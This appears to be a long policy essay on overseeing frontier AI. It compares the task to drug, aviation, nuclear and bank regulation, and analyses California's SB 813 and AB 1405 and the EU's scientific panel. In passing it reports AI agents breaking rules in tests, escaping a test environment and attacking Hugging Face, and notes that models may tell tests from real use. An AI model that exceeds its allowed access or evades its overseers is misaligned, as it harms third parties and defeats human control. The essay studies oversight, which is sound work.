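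Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop towards pre-market approval in stages, as American drug regulation did. The 1906 drug law let officials inspect drugs on sale and remove them, but companies needed no approval before launching one. Pre-market review came in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as trials and statistics improved. AI regulation could begin with registration, reporting duties and incident records, from which officials would learn what to measure. Large training runs also need so much computing power that data centres may be able to detect the ones that developers don't report. The EU is closer to the American position of 1906 than to that of 1938, because the AI Office can evaluate a model and restrict its sale, but a developer does not need its permission to launch.

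Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in this gradual approach. Drug law advanced largely through disasters, and a society may not recover from the worst AI disaster in time to learn from it.

### The case for pre-approval and the case against

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes a more favourable view, finding several of the FDA's methods worth copying in AI regulation. The institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, brought together specialists in AI and medicine. The report does not say whether the United States needs a new agency.

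The FDA makes companies prove that a drug is safe, whereas AI regulation usually leaves journalists, researchers and underfunded officials to prove harm after release. The FDA's control over market access also gives companies a stronger reason to obey than a fine, which a rich company can treat as a business cost. And the FDA reviews a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety. Officials can't weigh an AI product's risks against its benefits if the only evidence of the benefits is the developer's advertising.

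AI Now also stresses how much information the system produces. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. An AI regulator that required good evidence before launch could similarly lead developers to invest in better tests. If the regulator published the results, independent researchers could use them, which would help outsiders with measurement more than another open call for comments would.

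AI Now agrees with Carpenter and Ezell that the method suits specific applications better than general-purpose models. Officials can check an X-ray-reading program against known diagnoses, but they can't list every use of a model that writes code, gives advice and runs other software. For such models, AI Now suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models and training data so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

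Critics think pre-approval would do more harm than good. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call it a recipe for technological stagnation. In medicine, delay does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs entering the American market, though later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. Regulators are also more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, which encourages excessive caution.

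The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that licensing leads to regulatory capture, political interference and legal uncertainty. An agency could punish a company that the president dislikes by demanding one more review. This worry is reasonable, since CAISSI's senior officials are due to move to the White House. But Cato considers the American government's informal vetting of models in 2026 worse than an FDA process would be. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so difficult to apply that it shut the models down. According to Cato, the government gave its evidence verbally, without a report from an expert-led evaluation, and lifted the controls only after private talks.

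Cato argues that a law passed by Congress would require officials to give public reasons for their decisions, which companies and scientists could challenge. It wants such a law to cover only significant risks and to limit what officials may do. Supporters and opponents of licensing thus agree that people outside government can correct a decision only if they can read the reasons for it.

### The analogy, feature by feature

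Drug regulation relies on six features that may or may not have a counterpart in frontier AI. The last column lists the regulatory tasks that suffer most if the counterpart is weak.

| Drug regulation | Closest counterpart in frontier AI | Tasks that suffer |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | A saved copy of a model, whose behaviour depends on its tools and safeguards | Measuring hazards, drafting rules |
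| A measurable dose and outcome | Benchmark scores for some abilities | Measuring hazards, deciding acceptable risk |
| Controlled trials | Comparisons of people working with and without a model | Measuring hazards |
| Patients with first-hand knowledge | Users, mainly for everyday faults | Finding hazards, deciding acceptable risk |
| Independent clinicians | Outside testers and business customers | Finding hazards, checking compliance |
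| Compelled data | EU information requests; mostly voluntary disclosure elsewhere | Checking compliance, enforcing |

A regulator can verify that a company is running the same saved model that an evaluator tested, much as a chemist can confirm that a pill contains the approved substance. But the match proves less for a model, because its behavior also depends on its setup. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, might have behaved differently with all their usual safeguards on. A rule for frontier AI therefore has to cover the whole setup, including the tools a model can use and the networks it can reach, and specify which changes require a new test.

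The nearest equivalent to a medical outcome in frontier AI is a benchmark score, but medicine shows why a convenient measurement can mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because this seemed likely to prevent deaths. A trial in the late 1980s found that patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. A model's refusal to answer dangerous questions in a test could be an equally poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, especially if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Frontier AI also has no unit of dose. The EU's threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not how much of the hazard reaches anyone.

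Researchers can run controlled trials of some AI risks, for example by giving half of a group of volunteers access to a model and comparing how well both halves do at a harmless laboratory task. But they cannot give a dangerous model to some randomly chosen countries and withhold it from others. Drug trials can also show that a reaction is probably rare. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3/*n* of similar patients, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is about 0.05. For 3,000 patients, that limit is one in 1,000. Three thousand safe answers from a chatbot give no such assurance against an attacker, who will keep searching for a prompt that works and then reuse it. Outside testers can help because they search as an attacker would.

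The closest equivalent to patients' knowledge is that of ordinary users, who notice wrong answers, manipulation and other faults in daily use. Few people have experienced the gravest hazards, and those who have may not know the cause, as Hugging Face found. The people at risk are also harder to identify. AIDS activists could claim to speak for a definite group, but a large cyberattack could harm almost anyone. This is a reason to choose a citizens' panel from the whole population instead of inviting a model's users.

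Doctors and insurers act as what AI Now calls a second line of defence, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug even after the FDA approves it. A bank or hospital can likewise refuse to buy access to a model, but it has no professional duty to protect strangers and often can't see how the developer tested the model. Independent evaluators know more, but they usually depend on the developer for any deeper access they need. A regulator could strengthen this second line by guaranteeing evaluators access and letting them publish unwelcome results.

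A legislature could supply the power to compel data more easily than the other features, since it depends more on law than on the technology. The EU already has this power. But even drug companies do not always provide the data they promise. A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that, five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A regulator also needs staff to read the data. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, whereas the AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work.

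### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Some of the most useful information may never enter the records a regulator demands, because the people who have it are afraid to write it down. Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a Virginia hillside after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction for Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no channel to pass the warning to TWA.

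The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's staff may call to ask for details, then detach the part of the form with the reporter's name and send it back. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports in a public database. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

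People report aviation safety problems partly because doing so can protect them. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. People also have a reason to report because they can see that their reports lead to warnings and repairs.

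With a similar channel for AI developers' staff, the OpenAI team that saw agents breaking the rules in May 2026 could have filed a confidential report. That could have prompted other companies to check their own tests much sooner, just as a report from the United crew might have warned TWA.

The aviation scheme would need changes to work for AI, however. A pilot mainly fears the regulator, which can promise not to punish, but an AI engineer is more likely to fear losing a job or valuable shares. A government would have to forbid employers from retaliating and make secrecy agreements unenforceable against such reports. Anonymity is also harder to preserve, because thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, while perhaps a dozen people know about a particular training run. The body receiving reports might have to delay publication or combine several of them. This body should also be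 separate from the agency that investigates companies, as NASA is from the FAA. Like entries in the AI Incident Database, such reports are better for finding hazards than for counting them.

### Inspectors who stay at the plant

Confidential reporting depends on an insider recognising a problem and choosing to report it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, also stations its own resident inspectors on site. It began doing this in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The inspectors have offices at the plant and can go where they need to without an escort, and the operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

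An inspector on site every week learns what normal operation looks like and can notice a gradual change that a visitor would miss. The company also can't prepare for a known inspection date. Both advantages matter for frontier AI, where danger can arise during training or internal use as well as at launch. An inspector with access to all of OpenAI's teams might have connected the May warnings with the July outage, and with the right legal powers could have asked for a halt before the attack.

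Continuous access does not guarantee that inspectors will recognise a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. Warning signs had accumulated for years, including filters that kept clogging with rust, and inspectors knew of some but did not recognise how serious they were. Inspectors of frontier AI would have a harder job because they would have no agreed list of warning signs.

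There would also need to be many of them. Large banks have similar supervision, and in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest. Teams of 20 at six frontier developers would take 120 people, almost as many as work at the AI Office. Fees from the companies could pay for them, as they do for much nuclear and drug regulation. But AI Now warns that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage over it.

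To reduce the risk of cultural capture, the NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Bank supervisors also compare several institutions on the same issue, which makes it easier to notice that one has been getting lenient treatment.

Outsiders can't replace resident inspectors, because no company or government would give thousands of volunteers permanent access to frontier models and security systems. But they can check inspectors' work if they have access to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes most of its inspection reports, leaving out sensitive security details. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, used such documents for years to criticise both plant operators and the NRC. Bank supervisors, by contrast, keep most of their findings confidential, so outside experts often learn of a problem only when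 a bank is already failing.

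## Laws and proposals that combine a regulator with outside expertise

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are government employees, but since 2019 researchers and lawmakers have designed ways for people outside government to do similar work on AI. In 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may do that work. The designs differ mainly in how much they leave to outsiders, which ranges from supplying an agency with tools and reports to writing detailed rules and deciding whether a company has followed them.

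### Dual Governance

*Dual Governance* (Ghosh and Lakshmi, 2023) proposes the design closest to crowdsourcing. Existing US agencies, such as NIST and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would set minimum standards for generative AI and enforce them with inspections and fines. A community of researchers, developers and users would build safety tools and audit models, and the agencies would use the results to update their standards.

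Many such tools already existed in 2023. Glaze, for example, slightly alters a digital artwork to make it harder for an image generator to copy the artist's style. Artists can use it without a new law or permission from the image generator's developer. Watermarking hides a pattern in a model's text so that software can recognise it later. Other tools let people search training data for their own pictures.

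NIST, the FTC or a company they authorised would test whether each tool did what its makers claimed, then add it to a public registry. Certificates would expire so that tools had to keep up with the technology. Ghosh and Lakshmi judge this arrangement by six criteria and compare it with regulation alone and crowdsourced tools alone.

| Criterion | What it requires | Regulation alone | Crowdsourced tools alone |
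|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Understandable policies, each tied to a feasible technical solution | No | Yes |
| Uniformity | One interpretation of the technical requirements | Yes | No |
| Availability | Tools that small companies can afford and that work on many models | No | Yes |
| Nimbleness | Quick adjustment to new developments | No | Yes |
| Actionable recourse | Ways to contest an automated decision and report violations | Yes | No |
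| Transparency | Public tools and methods, where reasonable | No | Yes |

They conclude that the combination meets all six, but these scores are their own judgements, and a combination can lose strengths as well as gain them. They suggest that an agency might certify new tools every six months. If the most capable model keeps its lead for about seven weeks, nearly four models would hold the lead between rounds, so a tool that had to wait for its certificate would no longer be nimble. They also expect that validating tools would take agencies very little extra effort. The flaw reports at DEF CON in 2024 suggest otherwise, since each of the 200 needed something like a small peer review.

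Ghosh and Lakshmi make a stronger argument about enforcement. A community can use its tools to show that a company has broken a rule, but it can't punish the company. Relying on such tools alone also leaves people to defend themselves, so an artist who has never heard of Glaze gets no protection. Ghosh and Lakshmi call this a "guerrilla defense" that could quickly become chaotic, and conclude that government agencies must enforce the rules.

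The framework covers copyright, misinformation, economic effects, consent and bias in commercial products. Ghosh and Lakshmi deliberately exclude existential harms and people who knowingly break the rules, and they assume that companies will obey government mandates. A frontier regulator has to plan for the cases they exclude. Individual protection also works badly against the gravest hazards. The tools artists use to treat their own pictures have no equivalent against a pathogen that somebody else made with an AI model's help.

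The parts on auditing and reporting extend to frontier AI more easily, because a regulator can check an outsider's evidence whether it concerns a biased image generator or an agent that has escaped from a test. The registry could also be useful. Government testers already share open collections of model evaluations, and an agency could certify those it had checked for errors, though it would have to keep the most dangerous tests off the public list.

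### Private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would hand much more of the regulator's work to outsiders. They proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, which writes the detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them. The government supervises the private regulators and can take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to lead private regulators to invent better and cheaper methods and to attract technical staff a government office could not afford.

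*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) later proposed a voluntary version, in which government authorises several private bodies and a developer may submit to one of them. The body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer is protected from tort liability (claims for damages) when its customers misuse its models.

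If a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses from the developer, and the criminal probably can't pay. The public gives up part of its right to compensation, so it benefits overall only if private oversight reduces such attacks enough to make up for that loss.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that private bodies should try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A private body could also pass safety information between competing developers, who might break competition law by exchanging it directly. He would regulate the company instead of the individual model, because developers now update their models almost weekly. His scheme would cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A public regulator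 could also adopt this part of his proposal, which would close a gap that some lawyers see in the EU's AI Act.

### Does competition improve oversight?

Competition among overseers usually gives developers more of what they want, because the developers being inspected are the customers. Some developers want strict oversight because it reassures buyers or catches costly mistakes. Others may look for the most lenient overseer.

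Suppose that a strict overseer costs a developer *d* more per year than a lenient one, in fees and delays, and that both provide the same legal protection, worth *V*. The government detects lenient oversight with probability *q* and then withdraws the protection. A developer that cares only about these costs will choose the strict overseer if

$$qV > d$$

If the protection is worth $200 million and strictness costs $30 million, the government has to detect lenient oversight more than 15% of the time. That requires staff who can tell good oversight of a frontier model from bad. A market in private regulators therefore still depends on specialist expertise within government, even though it is supposed to reduce the need for it.

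Hadfield and Clark's plan to judge private regulators by outcomes works best for frequent harms, such as fraud. It works badly for catastrophes, because a government that waited for outcomes could not tell a good regulator from a lenient one in time. If a good regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and a lenient one lets it rise to 1 in 100, the good one has a 99% chance of no disaster in ten years and the lenient one still has a 90% chance.

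Evidence from other industries supports the worry about shopping. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied credit rating agencies, which usually earn their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. As a third agency, Fitch, won business from the two leaders, ratings rose and became less useful for predicting which companies would default. Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues (2013) found that garages in New York State passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more local competitors.

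The best evidence on a remedy comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013). Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

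The Gujarat auditors remained private, so private inspection can work if the company does not control the inspector's income. The last part of the remedy is harder to copy for frontier AI, because two honest testers may get different results from the same model, whereas a second auditor can measure the smoke from a chimney again. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a regulatory market mathematically and found that rewarding private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour could fail, because companies would adjust to how hard each regulator looked. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment if they miss something they should have caught, although the government would again have to find out what the regulators missed.

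### How California's bill changed

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to put private governance into law. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813*, lists Fathom as the bill's source. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he published his framework.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill's successive versions. In 2025 the bill would have let the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. Later versions dropped this presumption and provided for a state AI standards commission, which lawmakers then removed.

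The final law gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the state Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7, but no senator voted against the final version in August. Lawmakers may have found the weaker bill easier to accept, or the summer's incidents may have persuaded them that the state needed outside auditors.

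Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must consider at least four things when it sets the criteria:

- whether the organisation can assess a model's risks and say which measurements and methods it used
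- whether it has people with enough technical skill
- how it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is free of the assessed company's control

An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't stop a company from replacing a critical IVO with a more lenient one the next year, so the main incentive behind the false reports in Gujarat remains.

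Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Their main incentive under the law is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to the performance of the audit and does not mention its result, so a developer could try to cite an audit that found serious faults, though the other side would presumably ask to see the findings.

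### Who may audit

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The term covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A hobbyist who looks for ways around a chatbot's safeguards is not conducting such an audit, so the law should not prevent most outside testing.

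Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register by submitting their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of how they work. They don't have to pass an examination, so registration is not a licence in the usual sense. The state publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Any real test of skill will come from the criteria for IVOs, a smaller, voluntary tier above the registered auditors.

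Most of AB 1405's protection is in its rules for conducting an audit. Apart from reasonable pay for the audit, an auditor may not have an interest in the company that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It may not assess its own work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the company until the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait another 12 months. Dropping the wait may make auditors easier to recruit, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer.

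Licensed accounting firms count as meeting these independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Those standards cover competence only in general terms, so a firm can be independent and still lack people who know how to test whether an AI agent can escape from its environment.

The greatest weakness of these laws is that they give the state no routine way to learn what auditors find out about a frontier model. The auditor must give its report to the audited company, but neither law requires anyone to send it to the state or publish it. IVOs will report to the agency and the legislature every year, but on their methods, governance and funding, and they may withhold parts to protect trade secrets or security. The state can obtain information when it investigates an auditor's conduct.

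AB 1405 gives the public a small role. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through a state website, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. People outside the company will rarely see enough of an audit to know it was bad, so the most useful reports will probably come from auditors' own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

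Audit reports must also describe any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. If California later required companies to publish a summary, outside researchers could use the description of these gaps to judge how far to trust an auditor's approval. METR and Redwood included similar information in their report on the Hugging Face attack, and it was one of the more useful parts.

Neither law sets how much risk is acceptable. SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them, so an auditor could confirm that a company had fully complied with a lax framework.

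The agency expected even this modest system, in the version then under discussion, to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the entire yearly allocation of CAISI, the federal testing centre.

### The order to go faster, and the proposals to go further

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The recitals in *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) refer to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. According to the order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so the state's rules can reach many developers even without a federal law.

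| Requirement | Date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and applications for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The registry date comes from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December. Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Whichever registry date is right, these auditors will start work long before California bans unregistered ones. Their work will fall under the Californian rules only if it also covers the controls companies need to comply with state law.

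The order also asked for advice on stronger measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four: IVOs working on site at frontier developers, outside verification of developers' safety documents, a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an IVO would keep checking, and a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) identifies the four advisers as Hadfield, the technologist Jason Goldman, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Rob Reich.

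Their advice contributed to recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not companies, would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

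These are still proposals, but they would reverse much of the original bill. The 2025 version would have had private bodies certify models and let developers choose whether to take part. Under the recommendations, the state would set the standards and require testing. Hadfield's involvement is consistent with regulatory markets, which also require the government to set the goals and make participation compulsory.

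The proposals would address SB 813's lack of compulsion, but the state would need timely information to use a shutdown power. If an on-site IVO saw AI agents attacking another company, its ordinary audit report would still go to its client. Legislators would have to require the IVO to warn the state directly and specify how certain it must be first.

The state's consultation rules favour specialists. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also consult, "as appropriate", any of a long list of others, including consumer, labour and civil society organisations. The law does not guarantee ordinary citizens a part in the decisions, even though a limit on self-improving AI would depend heavily on how much risk people want to take.

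### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act creates a panel of outside scientists to advise the AI Office. The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise and requires them to be independent of AI providers. Its 2025 call for candidates provided for 60 members. Other academics can send the panel evidence, but only members take part in its decisions.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", which would put its provider under the Act's stricter duties. The second ground is useful when a model was trained with less computation than the legal threshold but has similar capabilities to models above it.

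The alert must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or take other measures, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

The researchers who traced the German wiki edits to OpenAI could not demand its logs. If researchers like them convince the panel, it can present their evidence in a form that gives officials a clear legal basis to act, and the Commission can demand the logs. The Act does not say how the public should reach the panel, so this route depends on the panel's scientists noticing outside work or knowing the people who do it.

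Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office's safety requests in August 2026 followed the panel's advice. If that is right, the panel has already influenced enforcement. But the panel can advise without sending a formal alert, and it is unclear whether it has ever sent one. If the Commission published each alert and its response, with dangerous details removed, outsiders could judge whether officials listen. Publication would also make it harder for officials to ignore an inconvenient warning about a company whose cooperation they need.

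### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, between California's two laws and the order that sped them up, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. TheWrap reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that is broader and vaguer than a promise to admit evaluators.

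Embedded evaluators could have many of the advantages of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, but how much they learn depends on their agreement with the company. Under the limits OpenAI set for METR and Redwood, an embedded evaluator could work on site for a year without assessing whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

A nuclear inspector's right to enter a plant comes from the law, so the operator cannot withdraw it after a critical report. An AI company that has only pledged publicly to give outside evaluators access can choose the evaluator, set the terms and later change its mind, though doing so would hurt its reputation somewhat. But it can also offer access sooner than a legislature can require it, which matters when models change every few weeks.

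The most important development since the pledges has been the attempt to make the same idea a legal duty. In an order issued six days after Amodei's essay, Newsom asked whether California should require on-site independent verification organizations (IVOs). The November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory. The White House accord, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed at the end of September, is weaker because it does not give public inspectors access.

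A pledge is most useful if a company and its evaluator publish their agreement, including what the evaluator may see, who pays and whom the evaluator may warn. If they don't, the public will know that an outsider is present but not what that person is allowed to do. Publishing the agreement would also let legislators copy the terms that worked.

### Who knows, who pays and who can compel

The designs combine knowledge and legal power in different ways.

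| Design | Who supplies knowledge | Who pays them | Who sees internal records | Who can compel a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Governance | Anyone with a tool, an audit or a complaint | Nobody, or their own employers and funders | Agencies, through inspections | Agencies |
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | The developers | The private regulators | Private regulators, backed by the government |
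| California's 2026 laws | Registered auditors and IVOs | The audited company | Auditors, as far as the company agrees | Nobody, under these two laws |
| California's recommendations | Independent testers | Not yet settled | Testers | The state |
| EU scientific panel | Scientists chosen by the Commission | The Commission | The AI Office, which can share with the panel | The AI Office |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom the company admits | Depends on the agreement | Evaluators, within agreed limits | Nobody outside the company |

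Only Dual Governance gives a crowd a regular role, which is mainly to find hazards. The EU's panel could pass on what a crowd finds, and Californians will be able to report bad auditors. Otherwise, the outsiders are specialists chosen by a government or company. Specialists are a reasonable choice for measuring dangerous capabilities and checking internal records. But auditors have no duty to read reports from the public, so a state that also wanted public warnings would have to add a separate channel for them.

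Rules on payment matter most for checking compliance. California's laws forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the result but let the company choose its auditor. The state could charge all frontier developers a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign the auditors itself, as the researchers arranged in Gujarat. Rotating auditors between companies would also let the auditors compare safety practices, but it would increase the risk of leaking trade secrets.

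The private governance proposals give outsiders the largest role in drafting rules. Specialists who work with models every day may write better technical rules than a legislature, and update them sooner. But if companies can switch to a competing overseer, they can influence the rules without any public consultation. A government could limit this influence by requiring every private regulator to publish its draft rules and explain its responses to serious objections, as American agencies must.

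None of these designs gives ordinary citizens a binding role in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ghosh and Lakshmi come closest with public meetings, but the agencies in their design would still set the standards. California's proposed power to cap self-improving AI would be a natural subject for a citizens' assembly.

Compulsory enforcement stays with public authorities, even in the private schemes, because a private regulator's orders depend on its government licence. Under Ball's voluntary version, a developer that loses its certificate loses only its protection from some lawsuits. That may be enough to influence a company that fears large claims, but it would not stop a test that is already attacking someone else's network.
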